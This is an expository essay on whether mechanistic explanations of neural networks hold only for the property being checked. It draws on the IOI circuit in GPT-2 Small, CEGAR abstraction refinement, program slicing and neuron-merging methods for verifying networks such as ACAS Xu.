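# Should mechanistic explanations of AI models be relative to the behavior being checked?

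## What does it mean to tie an explanation to a behavior?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. Developers choose how to train a network, but they don't write the steps it uses to turn an input into an output. Those steps are encoded in millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. A mechanistic explanation describes which internal parts of the network produce some behavior, and how. A list of every multiplication would be complete, but nobody would understand it, so a useful explanation has to be much shorter than the network. Its author must therefore decide what to leave out, and a detail that is safe to omit for one question may matter a great deal for another. Is an explanation then valid only for the property its author had in mind, or can it be true of the model itself?

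### Mary, John and GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small is a language model with about 124 million parameters. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The sensible next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. This task is called indirect object identification, or IOI.

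Running the model on this sentence produces activations, the intermediate numbers computed between the text and the logits. Unlike the parameters, the activations change from one sentence to the next. The units that compute them are the model's components. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

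A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims produces a behavior. For IOI, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads and matched it to a rule: find the names in the sentence, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before. Others pass that signal to the name mover heads, which therefore attend more to "Mary" than to "John" and copy the name they attend to into the prediction.

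Watching activations is not enough to establish this, because a component can carry information that nothing later in the network uses. Researchers therefore use interventions, in which they deliberately change an internal value while the model runs and observe the effect on the output. An ablation is an intervention that tries to remove a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or a value from another input.

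The choice of replacement affects what a head's "contribution" means. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activation as a constant offset, so they used averages. They averaged over sentences of the same form as the IOI sentences but with three unrelated names. One name occurs twice in every IOI sentence, so an average over IOI sentences would have preserved the repetition that the circuit is supposed to detect. Their average removes the repetition and the identity of the names but keeps the information that a name stands in a given place. A head's contribution is therefore whatever it adds beyond what this average preserves.

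### From a behavior to a property

A behavior is something the model does on some set of inputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) represent a behavior by a set of prompts and measure it with a performance metric. "Completing IOI sentences" is a behavior in this sense. A target property is a precise statement about the model's behavior, so unlike the behavior itself, it can be true or false.

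The same behavior can be described by many properties, and GPT-2 Small has only some of them. Over 100,000 generated sentences, Wang and colleagues found that the logit of the correct name exceeded that of the other name by 3.56 on average, and was higher 99.3% of the time. The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%. So the model nearly always ranks Mary above John, but sampling from its probabilities would produce Mary only about half the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on the same task. This may be lower than 99.3% because the prompts were different, or because the correct name had to beat the whole vocabulary and not just the other name.

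Formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs, uses a stricter format. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) states the problem for neural networks with a condition on inputs and a description of unsafe outputs. The network passes if no permitted input leads to an unsafe output. If ranking "John" above "Mary" counts as unsafe, GPT-2 Small fails despite its average margin of 3.56, because it does this in 0.7% of the sentences.

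### Four things a claim depends on

A claim about a mechanism is relative to four things, which together form its index: the target property, the input domain (the set or distribution of inputs the claim covers), the permitted interventions and the tolerated error. Researchers often put the headline claim in the abstract and most of the index in the methods section. For the IOI circuit, the headline claim would be "these 26 heads perform the task", and the index is as follows.

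| Part of the index | The IOI claim |
|---|---|
| Target property | On average, the logit of the indirect object exceeds the logit of the subject by 3.56 |
| Input domain | Sentences from 15 templates with random one-token names, places and objects |
| Permitted interventions | Replace every attention head outside the circuit, position by position, with its average over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names; leave the MLPs, normalization and embeddings alone |
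| Tolerated error | A gap of 0.46 in the average logit difference, or 13% |

The average difference falls from 3.56 to about 3.10 when the circuit's heads are the only heads running normally. Wang and colleagues measured this gap of 0.46 rather than setting it as a limit beforehand, so the last row shows the gap a reader has to tolerate to accept the claim. The row on interventions also needs a large qualification. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer perform the task, so the 26 heads perform it only when the MLPs are running normally too.

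Changing one row, such as the input domain, can be enough to undo a claim. Wang and colleagues inserted a middle sentence that mentions Mary again, so that both names occur twice. The model then ranked "John" above "Mary" in 23.4% of the passages, up from 0.7%. Heads that normally attend to the second "John" now also attended to the second "Mary". That pattern occurs in neither the IOI sentences nor the three-name sentences, and Wang and colleagues considered it beyond the scope of their analysis.

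A cleaner comparison changes only the interventions and keeps the networks and task the same. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compressed one layer of a small network that classifies handwritten digits, keeping the 256 of 512 units whose activations varied most. The test replaces some of the kept units' values with values from another image, in both the original and compressed networks, and counts how often the two predict the same digit. They agreed 99.0% of the time when each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Under the heavier swaps, how error was measured also mattered. In a separate check, Asiaee obtained a fidelity of 0.674 by counting differing predictions and 0.578 by measuring the distance between the predicted probabilities.

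Asiaee concludes that every such score should be reported with its distributions of inputs and interventions. Hadad and colleagues likewise define a faithful circuit relative to an input domain, the values that replace the missing components, and a tolerance. The index used here gives the target property a separate entry, because otherwise a metric such as the logit difference determines it implicitly.

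### Three answers

Suppose someone has the IOI explanation and also wants to know whether GPT-2 Small ever completes such a sentence with a name that isn't in the text. How much does the explanation help?

On one view, every explanation is relative to a property, so it doesn't carry over to other behaviors without new work. Simplifying a network means leaving something out, and whether the loss is harmless depends on what the simplified version is for. The IOI account would then be a property-relative explanation, valid only for the logit difference between two names. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) formalizes a similar idea by defining abstraction between models that come with given sets of queries. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a looser, practical version called pragmatic interpretability,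 which treats explanation as relative to a purpose and judges it by success on downstream tasks.

The opposite answer is that explanations describe the model itself, and people then use them to check properties. Such an explanation is property-neutral, meaning that it claims to describe the mechanism regardless of which property is checked later. GPT-2 Small's parameters are fixed, so whether its name mover heads copy names does not depend on the question being asked. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the field's aim as finding intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications of a network's known but opaque details. This description mentions no target property. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives a reason to want property-neutral explanations. Auditors sometimes ask whether a hidden mechanism lies behind benign behavior, and the network's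 outputs alone can hardly settle that question because it is about how the network computes.

The third answer separates the explanation from the claims people make with it. Researchers can reuse the explanation, but they must specify which behavior each claim is about. For the question about absent names, they may reuse the 26 heads and their roles as a hypothesis about where to look. They may not reuse the finding that the circuit recovered 87% of performance, because that figure measures another property. Joshi and colleagues come close to this position when they ask researchers to state the quantity they are estimating, the interventions that bear on it, and which rival explanations the evidence cannot distinguish.

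The IOI study contains a small test of these answers. Earlier work had identified induction heads, which respond to a repeated token A by attending to the token B that followed it earlier and raising B's probability. Wang and colleagues found two such heads in the IOI circuit and confirmed this behavior on random sequences of tokens. Within the IOI circuit, though, the heads' output carries the position of the first "John" to later heads. Only the description of what the heads attend to carried over from one setting to the other, not the description of what they accomplish. This is a problem both for the view that nothing carries over and for the view that a head's role stays the same. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) cautions that even if an attention head matters under ablation, researchers should not assign it a general role without matched interventional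 tests.

The main disagreement is about whether a simplification of a model can be small enough to understand and still complete enough to use on questions that nobody had thought of when it was made. This is an empirical question, and evidence from two attention heads in a small model from 2019 cannot settle it.

### Three ways to simplify a network

Three research traditions replace a network with something simpler, and they bring in the target property at different points.

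Property-preserving reduction, a technique from program verification, replaces a system with a smaller one that can do everything the original can and possibly more. A safety property proved for the smaller system therefore also holds for the original. One standard method, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), starts with a coarse version of the system and adds detail only where that version violates the property in a way the original cannot.

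Causal abstraction relates a network to a simpler algorithm, such as the rule about repeated names, by mapping the network's states to the algorithm's. An intervention on the algorithm and the matching intervention on the network must have matching effects, so equal outputs alone are not enough.

Circuit analysis keeps some of a model's components and ablates the rest. A faithfulness score then measures how closely the kept components reproduce the full model's behavior, given the chosen ablation method and metric.

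In verification, researchers specify the property first and design the whole construction around it. In circuit work, they specify it through their choice of metric, often without saying so. Causal abstraction doesn't require them to name a property, but they still have to choose the algorithm and the interventions.

### Why the difference matters for safety

Barez and colleagues list the purposes for which mechanistic methods are most needed, including finding intentions that do not show in a model's outputs, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees that hold beyond the tested inputs. Running more prompts cannot establish any of these, so researchers may be tempted to rely on evidence about a related property that they can check.

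*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own behavior, measures two closely related properties. One is how much an intervention shifts the next-token probabilities at a single position, and the other is the text of the explanation the model writes. An intervention can shift the probabilities by a fraction of a percent and leave the text unchanged, so a shift that small is not evidence that the intervention affected the text, and unchanged text is not evidence that it had no effect inside the model. The paper therefore rules out using a result on one measurement to make up for a failed result on the other.

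Joshi and colleagues discuss a case closer to deployment, in which an experimenter changes a model's activations and the model then refuses requests more or less often. The result supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. It does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. When Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as claiming more than their evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings, and their count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". But a safety reviewer has to rely on the same verbs, and may well assume that a claim about "the refusal circuit" covers attacks that nobody tried.

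## How does program verification build an abstraction for one property?

Like the safety reviewer, engineers who verify hardware and software have long worked with systems too large to check in full. They check a smaller version and use theorems to determine which conclusions also hold for the real system. These theorems also show how far a simplification depends on the property it was built to check.

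### Too many states

Model checking is an automatic way to decide whether a system with finitely many states has a given property. A state records the value of every variable at one moment. Transitions define which states can follow which, and a run is an endless sequence of states that starts in an initial state and follows the transitions. Each state also has labels, such as "error" or "lamp on", and a property can refer to states only through their labels. As Grumberg (2002) explains in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, a model checker takes a model and a property and determines whether the model has the property. If it does not, the checker also produces a counterexample, which shows how the system violates the property.

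Checking is fast for properties stated in CTL, a widely used logic, because the time grows only in proportion to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the property. But the model itself can be very large. Two variables with four values each and a reset switch give 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and every further bit of memory doubles the number. Verifiers call this growth the state explosion problem. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, verified an arithmetic circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each, which can reach more than 10¹³⁰⁰ states, too many for any computer to list one by one.

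### Grouping states

The usual remedy is to sort the states into groups and treat each group as a single abstract state. In the standard scheme, existential abstraction, a group is initial if at least one member is initial. One group has a transition to another if at least one member of the first has a transition to at least one member of the second.

Replacing each state in a run of the original system with its group gives a run of the abstraction, because every step in the original has a matching step in the abstraction. The abstraction can also have runs that match no run of the original, because an abstract run may enter a group through one member and leave it through another, even when no transitions connect the two. The abstraction is therefore an over-approximation, which allows every behavior of the original and possibly more.

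If no abstract run reaches an error, no original run does either, because every original run has an abstract counterpart. But an abstract run may reach an error even when the original program is safe. An error that occurs only in the abstraction is called a spurious counterexample.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, give the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red, so it keeps returning to red on every run. If we group green and yellow into one state, "go", the transition from green to yellow becomes a transition from "go" to itself, and the abstract light can stay on "go" forever. The model checker then reports a violation that no real light of this design could produce.

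All the states in a group must agree on every label that the property mentions. Clarke and colleagues call a grouping that meets this condition *appropriate* for the property. Without this condition, a group could contain both safe states and error states, and it would be unclear whether a run that enters the group has reached an error.

Engineers can also simplify a system by removing behavior rather than adding it, which produces an under-approximation. Any violation found in it also occurs in the original system, but finding none doesn't prove that the original has none. Testing a language model on a sample of prompts has the same limitation.

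Since the full model is often too large to build, tools usually derive the abstraction directly from the program's text, which tends to add transitions. Clarke and colleagues describe a model of a car that obeys a traffic light. If a tool abstracts the car and the light separately and then combines them, the car can drive on red, which it can't do if the tool combines them first. The extra transitions only add behavior, so a proof that no run reaches an error remains valid, but there will be more false alarms.

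### The refinement loop

An engineer can choose the groups by hand, but this takes skill. Clarke and colleagues automated the choice with CEGAR, which they first presented in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000).

1. **Abstract.** Put two states in the same group if they agree on every label in the property and on every branching condition in the program.
2. **Check.** Run the model checker on the abstraction. If the property holds there, it holds in the original, and the loop ends.
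3. **Test the counterexample.** Otherwise the checker returns an abstract run through some groups G₁, G₂, …, Gₙ. Let S₁ be the set of initial states in G₁. Let S₂ be the states in G₂ that the original can reach in one step from S₁, and continue in this way to Sₙ. If none of these sets is empty, the original has a matching run. The violation is real, and the loop ends.
4. **Split.** If Sᵢ₊₁ is the first empty set, the fault lies in Gᵢ. The states in Sᵢ are *dead ends*: the original can reach them along this path but cannot continue from them to the next group. Other members of Gᵢ, the *bad states*, do have a transition to the next group, but the original cannot reach them along this path. Split Gᵢ so that no group contains both kinds, and return to step 2.

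Some properties, such as "the light always returns to red", fail only on runs that go on forever. Their counterexamples end in a loop. A tool cannot follow the loop forever, but Clarke and colleagues proved that going around it m + 1 times is enough, where m is the number of states in the loop's smallest group, because by then some state in that group must have occurred twice.

The loop always terminates on a finite model. Each refinement splits a group of states into smaller, nonempty groups, so in the worst case each state ends up alone and the abstraction is the original system. The guarantee covers properties that must hold on all runs and whose counterexamples are either finite paths or paths that end in a loop. It has little practical value if the original has 10¹³⁰⁰ states, so the method is useful only when it stops early.

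Whether it does depends partly on how it splits groups. A group may also contain *irrelevant states*, which are neither dead ends nor bad, and the tool has to place these in one of the new groups too. In one small example, a group consists of the nine combinations of two variables with three values each. Splitting the values one way gives six new groups, while another way gives four. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest groups is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in all cases. Their tool instead simply separates the dead ends from everything else.

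The rule worked well enough on a multimedia processor that Fujitsu was developing, whose design had about 500 one-bit memory cells and 10,000 lines of code. Two existing model checkers could not handle the design. The CEGAR tool abstracted 144 of its roughly 350 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a subtle error.

### Five states and a lamp

A small example shows what the finished abstraction contains. The system has five states, numbered 0 to 4. It starts in state 0, and state 3 is an error. The transitions are 0→1, 1→4, 4→1, 2→3 and 3→3. A lamp is on in state 4 and off in the others.

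Suppose the target property is "no run reaches the error". This property depends only on the label "error", so CEGAR starts with two groups of states, {0,1,2,4} and {3}. The transition 2→3 gives the first group a transition to the second, so the model checker reports a one-step violation. The test of this counterexample starts with S₁ = {0}. State 0 leads only to state 1, which is not in {3}, so S₂ is empty and the counterexample is spurious. In CEGAR's terms, state 0 is a dead end, state 2 is bad, and states 1 and 4 are irrelevant.

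The refinement splits off state 2 and leaves the irrelevant states with the dead end, so the groups are {0,1,4}, {2} and {3}. All transitions from {0,1,4} lead back into {0,1,4}, so no abstract run reaches {3}. This proves that the error is unreachable in the original. The proof took one refinement and used three groups instead of five states.

The simple rule does worse here because it separates 0 from {1,2,4}, which leaves 2 in a group that the system can enter. The checker then finds a two-step spurious counterexample, and the tool separates 1 from {2,4}. A third refinement separates 4 from 2, which puts each state in its own group, so the proof uses the whole original system. Both proofs correctly establish the same property of the same system, so the abstraction depends on how the tool breaks ties as well as on the property.

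The three-group abstraction can't settle whether the lamp is ever on, because the group {0,1,4} contains two states with the lamp off and one with it on. In the actual system, the lamp comes on after two steps, at state 4. Labeling the whole group "off" would wrongly "prove" that the lamp is never on, while labeling it "on" would wrongly imply that the lamp is on from the start. Three groups were enough to check for the error because that check could ignore whether the lamp was on.

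CEGAR can answer the lamp question if it starts again from the new property, "the lamp is never on". The first groups are now {0,1,2,3} and {4}. The one-step counterexample is spurious, since state 0 does not lead directly to 4. Splitting off the bad state, 1, gives {0,2,3}, {1} and {4}, and the next counterexample, the path from 0 to 1 to 4, is real. This grouping puts the error state together with the initial state, which would be absurd in an abstraction for the error but does no harm here. A single abstraction for both questions could keep two states together only if both groupings do. No two states are together in both, so it would need all five states.

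In the index for the proof about the error, the target property is "no run reaches the error", the input domain is every initial state (here only 0), the tolerated error is zero, and no interventions are permitted. If someone set the system to state 2 by hand, it would reach the error one step later, but the proof would still be correct because it covers only what the system does when left alone. Causal abstraction, by contrast, requires a match under interventions as well.

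### From one property to a whole language

Each abstraction so far was built to check a single property. The preservation theorems are more general because they cover every property that a logic can express.

The logic CTL* combines labels with words about time, such as "next", "always" and "until", and with the phrases "on every run" and "on some run". Its fragment ACTL* leaves out "on some run" and allows "not" only in front of labels. ACTL* can express "Two processes never use the same resource at once". Expressing "From every state the system reaches, some continuation leads to a reset" requires the full CTL*, because the sentence says that a certain kind of run exists.

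The theorem for ACTL* uses a relation called simulation. One model simulates another if there is a way to pair their states that meets three conditions:

- Every initial state of the original has an initial partner in the simulating model.
- Paired states have the same labels.
- Whenever the original can step from one state to another, the partner of the first can step to a partner of the second.

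If the abstraction simulates the original, every ACTL* property that holds in the abstraction also holds in the original. An existential abstraction with an appropriate grouping always simulates the original. An abstraction built for one property can therefore be used to prove others, provided they are in ACTL* and mention only labels on which the states in each group agree.

A property that holds on some run of the abstraction may not hold on any run of the original. In the coarse grouping {0,1,2,4}, {3}, for example, some run reaches the error, but no run of the original does. For the same reason, Clarke, Grumberg and Long warn that engineers cannot show that a system is free of deadlock by finding a run that continues in the abstraction. They have to prove the stronger property that the system makes progress on every run. One of the three remarked in a footnote that engineers should want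 this anyway.

Bisimulation is stricter than simulation because each step in either model must have a matching step in the other. Bisimilar models have exactly the same CTL* properties, so a property that fails in the abstraction also fails in the original model. Properties of the form "on some run" carry over too. Grumberg calls this strong preservation and calls what simulation provides weak preservation. Loiseaux and colleagues (1995), among others, extended abstraction techniques to the mu-calculus, which is more expressive than CTL*.

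The grouping {0,1,4}, {2}, {3} is bisimilar to the original if "error" is the only label. States 0, 1 and 4 each step only to members of their own group, so they satisfy the same CTL* properties about errors. CEGAR was used to prove one property, but the abstraction it produced happens to give the right answer for every CTL* property about errors. This was established by a separate check of the steps in both directions, not by the CEGAR proof.

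Even bisimulation depends on the choice of labels. The table shows the coarsest grouping of the five states that preserves each class of properties in both directions.

| Properties to preserve | Coarsest grouping |
|---|---|
| All CTL* properties about errors | {0,1,4}, {2}, {3} |
| All CTL* properties about the lamp | {0}, {1}, {4}, {2,3} |
| All CTL* properties about errors and the lamp | {0}, {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
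| The same, but without the word "next" | {0,1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |

An abstraction can be smaller if it has to preserve fewer properties, for instance because the logic leaves out "next", as Nejati, Gurfinkel and Chechik point out in *Stuttering Abstraction for Model Checking*. The last row shows an example. Without "next", no property can distinguish a lamp that comes on after one step from one that comes on after two, so 0 and 1 can share a group. Aziz, Shiple and colleagues go further in *Formula-Dependent Equivalence for Compositional CTL Model Checking* and define when two states are equivalent with respect to a single CTL formula. They expect this to allow larger groups than bisimulation does, and they use it to shrink each part of a system before combining the parts.

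An abstraction can thus serve one property, a class of properties or everything that a rich logic can express about chosen labels. No abstraction other than the system itself is good for every question. Clarke, Grumberg and Long found that strong preservation, which requires an exact match, generally allows "very little simplification", so they mostly worked with abstractions that are reliable in only one direction.

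For example, to check that a circuit correctly multiplied two 16-bit numbers, they replaced one of the numbers and the output with their remainders after division by 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, one divisor at a time. No two of these divisors share a factor, and their product is 110,880, more than the 65,536 possible outputs, so the five remainders together determine the output. The whole check took less than 30 minutes, whereas checking the same formulas on the original circuit was impractical.

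But the specification allowed the circuit to signal an overflow instead of giving a product, so a circuit that always signaled an overflow would have passed. Remainders cannot rule this out, because they do not show how large a number is. Clarke, Grumberg and Long therefore built a second abstraction, which kept only the number of bits needed to write each number. In less than a minute, it showed that the circuit never signals an overflow when the two factors have at most 16 bits between them, and always does when they have at least 18. With 17 bits, the abstraction cannot determine whether an overflow should occur. Each abstraction was nearly useless for checking the other property, and the engineers had to notice for themselves that the second property needed checking.

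### Program slicing

Program slicing, which Mark Weiser developed around 1980, deletes statements from a program's text, whereas grouping merges states. Weiser (1981), in *Program Slicing*, presented evidence that programmers already do this in their heads when they debug, starting from the behavior that went wrong and ignoring the code unrelated to it.

A slice is relative to a criterion, which is a place in the program and a set of variables to watch there. In the journal version, also titled *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1984) defines a slice by two conditions. The slice must be obtainable by deleting statements from the original program. Whenever the original halts on an input, the slice must also halt on that input, with the watched variables taking the same values at the chosen place.

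One of Weiser's examples is a program that reads two numbers, X and Y, and sets TOTAL and SUM to zero. If X is at most 1, it sets SUM to Y. Otherwise it reads a third number, Z, and sets TOTAL to X times Y. The slice for TOTAL's final value keeps the lines that read X and Y, the line that sets TOTAL to zero, the test on X and the multiplication, and drops everything about SUM and Z. The slice for Z keeps the test on X and drops both TOTAL and SUM. Each slice is a working program that computes the same value for its variable as the full program does.

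Because of the condition about halting, a slice can show what TOTAL will be if the program finishes, but not that the program will finish. If the original gets stuck in an endless loop that does not affect the watched variable, the slice may leave the loop out and finish with a value that the original never produces.

Weiser also proved that no algorithm can always find the slice with the fewest statements, and he noted that there may be more than one such slice. Practical tools trace which variables can influence which others and keep every statement that might matter, so their slices are correct but sometimes larger than necessary. These slices are also easy to combine, because the slice for two sets of variables at the same place in the program consists of every statement in either set's slice.

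A slice leaves out less of a program when the program's parts are closely connected. Weiser took 19 student-written compilers, each 500 to 900 statements long, computed a slice for every statement that produced output, and merged slices that were nearly the same. The remaining slices overlapped heavily, and few statements belonged to only one slice. He attributed this to the close connections between the parts of a compiler.

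Hardware verifiers use a similar reduction, called cone of influence, which keeps only the variables that can affect the property. Clarke and colleagues compared it with their own method on seven designs. In the largest, which had 190 variables, cone of influence removed none, while their initial grouping abstracted 173 and verification was about 41 times faster. In another design, cone of influence had already removed 30 of 40 variables, and their method saved only a seventh of the time. Merging values can help even when every part of a system can affect the property.

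*Dynamic Program Slicing* (Korel and Laski, 1988) narrows the slicing criterion by adding the input. A dynamic slice has to reproduce the values of the chosen variables only for selected inputs, so it can leave out code that never runs on those inputs. This restricts the index's input domain as well as its target property.

A circuit in a neural network looks much like a program slice, but slicing GPT-2 Small by influence would remove almost nothing. All 144 of its attention heads can affect the next-token logits, so a slice for those logits would keep them all. Wang and colleagues narrowed the set to 26 heads only by restricting the input sentences, replacing the other heads' outputs with averages instead of deleting them, and accepting some error.

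## Can a neural network be simplified for one property?

Slicing removes little from a neural network because almost every neuron can affect the output. Merging neurons is more promising because it does not require any of them to be irrelevant. Verification researchers have used merging to build small substitutes for neural networks, each for checking a single property.

### The verification problem

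A neural network verification query consists of a network and the two conditions described earlier, one defining the permitted inputs and the other the unsafe outputs. A program called a verifier tries to find a counterexample, meaning a permitted input that leads to an unsafe output, or to prove that none exists.

A common test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and selects the one with the lowest score. One property is that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away. Here, the input condition is that the other aircraft is far away, and an output is unsafe if it selects any other advice.

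The inputs are continuous, so a verifier cannot try them all and must instead analyze the network's neurons. Most of them apply a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Each of these neurons is therefore either on or off, and 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verification is NP-complete even for simple networks and properties.

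### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, applied CEGAR to this problem. They first put the query into a standard form, in which the network has one output and is unsafe if that output exceeds some number c. Adding a few neurons can put many complicated conditions into this form. They then look for a smaller network whose output is at least as large as the original's on every permitted input. If the smaller network never exceeds c, the original doesn't either.

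The method classifies neurons by their effect on the output to find those that can safely share a single replacement. Raising a neuron's value raises the output if the neuron is "increasing" and lowers it if the neuron is "decreasing". Many neurons do both, through different connections, so the method copies each neuron and gives each copy only the connections that push the output in one direction. It also separates positive outgoing weights from negative ones, so one neuron can become four copies. Together, the copies do exactly what the original neuron did, so the network's output does not change.

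The method can then merge any two neurons of the same class in the same layer. If they are increasing, the merged neuron gets the larger of their two weights on each incoming connection. If they are decreasing, it gets the smaller. In both cases it gets the sum of their weights on each outgoing connection. Any error this introduces can only raise the final output.

Merging as much as possible leaves at most four neurons in each layer between the input and output. When this small network produces a spurious counterexample, the tool splits one neuron off from its group and checks again. It picks a neuron whose incoming weights and activation on that input differ greatly from those of the merged neuron. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds a way to delete neurons while keeping the upper bound, and uses the counterexample to choose which to restore.

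### One merge and three properties

Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(2x). The output is y = h₁ + h₂, which equals 3x because x is never negative. Both neurons are increasing, so they can merge. The merged neuron has the larger incoming weight, 2, and the sum of the outgoing weights, also 2, so the merged network computes ŷ = 2 × ReLU(2x) = 4x.

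Suppose the target property is y ≤ 5. The merged network has only one hidden neuron, and its output is at most 4, which is enough to prove that the property also holds for the original network.

If the property is instead y ≤ 3.5, the verifier can return x = 1 as a counterexample, since ŷ is then 4. But y is only 3, so the counterexample is spurious. The only possible refinement is to split the merged neuron, which restores the original network. The verifier can use the merged network to prove any limit of 4 or more, but none that is at least 3 and below 4, although the original network satisfies all of these. Changing only the limit, with the same network, inputs and kind of property, is therefore enough to make the reduction inadequate.

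An upper bound on y can't show that y is never negative, so the method has to treat −y as the output, which makes both neurons decreasing. The merged neuron now gets the smaller incoming weight, 1, so y is at least 2x. The same pair of neurons, which originally computes 3x, is simplified to 4x for one property and 2x for another.

The merge also depends on the input domain. If x could be −1 and the incoming weights were −1 and −2, the two neurons would have values of 1 and 2 and add up to 3. The merged network would take the larger weight, −1, and output only 2, so it would no longer be an upper bound. This cannot happen in later layers because their inputs come from ReLU neurons and are never negative.

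### Results on collision avoidance

Each ACAS Xu network has 310 neurons, including inputs and outputs. Elboher and colleagues checked two properties on all 45 networks, using an existing verifier, Marabou, with and without merging, and allowed 20 hours per query. Marabou settled 58 of the 90 queries with merging and 35 without. On the queries that both versions settled, the median time was 17 minutes with merging and almost 18 hours without.

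But the final merged networks used to settle these queries averaged 385 neurons, more than the originals. Copying neurons had enlarged the networks to as many as 1,200 hidden neurons, and merging removed fewer than copying had added. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. A reduction can evidently make a proof faster without leaving a smaller network to read.

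They also checked robustness, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the advice. On these queries the final networks had only 104 neurons on average, and the median time fell from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds. But merging settled only 805 of the 900 queries, fewer than the 893 that Marabou settled alone.

The same 45 networks therefore needed, on average, about 385 neurons for one set of queries and 104 for another. The target property may explain the difference, but so may the range of inputs, since each robustness query covers a small region around a single input. The averages also leave out queries that timed out. Still, they don't support the idea that each network has one natural reduced size.

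### Changing the property too

A heavily merged network can produce so many spurious counterexamples that checking it takes longer than checking the original. Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022), in *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, try to avoid this with CEGARETTE, a method that changes the property along with the network.

In the paper's example, the input x is between 20 and 21, the original network computes 34x, and the property is that the output never exceeds 800. The largest output is 714, so the property holds. The merged network computes 70x, which is between 1,400 and 1,470, so every permitted input is a spurious counterexample. The merged output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original output, so CEGARETTE raises the limit for the merged network from 800 to 1,486, and the merged network stays below it.

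However, to calculate the 686, the tool first had to establish that the original output is at most 714, which already proves the property. The same is true whenever a raised limit leads to a proof. CEGARETTE raises the limit from c to c + L − U, where U is the upper bound on the original output and L is the lower bound on the merged output. If the merged output never exceeds the new limit, then L can't exceed it either, so L ≤ c + L − U. Therefore U ≤ c, which proves the property on its own. A raised limit can still help the tool find real counterexamples, because it rules out some of the spurious ones.

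Cohen and colleagues tested CEGARETTE on ACAS Xu and on three networks that recognize handwritten digits, with 144 to 320 hidden neurons. It finished 2,674 queries, compared with 1,618 for the earlier merging method. They attribute the gain to changing the property, but much of it probably comes from the bounds on the original network. With the crudest way of computing bounds, CEGARETTE finished 397 of the ACAS Xu queries, the same number as the earlier method. With tighter bounds, it finished 851.

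### Which pixels are enough?

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses the same techniques to produce something closer to an explanation, by finding the parts of an input that guarantee a prediction. A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if the predicted class stays the same whenever those pixels keep their values and the others change within a fixed limit. It is minimal if dropping any one pixel from the set would break the guarantee.

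The standard procedure starts with every pixel in the set and tests, one pixel at a time, whether each one can be released. Each test is a verification query, so an image with 784 pixels needs 784 queries. Bassan and colleagues run these queries on merged networks, each built for one image and one set of free pixels by merging neurons that behave alike on those inputs. The merged network outputs a range of possible scores for each class. If the predicted class's range lies above all the others, the pixel can be released.

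In one small example with three inputs, fixing the third input is enough to guarantee the prediction. The coarsest merged network isn't enough to prove this, because its score range for the predicted class (17 to 59) overlaps with its range for the other class (4 to 28). After one refinement, the ranges are 37 to 55 and 8 to 22, which no longer overlap. On real networks, the tool starts with 10% of the neurons and adds another 10% at each refinement.

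Bassan and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier with seven hidden layers of 200 neurons and on two convolutional networks, a common design for images. The table shows average explanation sizes with the procedure limited to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively.

| Images | Time to finish, full network | Time to finish, merging | Pixels left at time limit, full network | Pixels left at time limit, merging |
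|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (784 pixels) | 208 s | 122 s | 409 | 204 |
| Everyday objects (1,024 pixels) | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 | 308 |
| Traffic signs (1,024 pixels) | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 | 231 |

With enough time, both procedures produce the same explanation, so merging only affects how much computation is needed. The guarantee of sufficiency is valuable because Anchors, a popular method that relies on sampling, produced sufficient explanations for at most 25% of the images in any of the three datasets.

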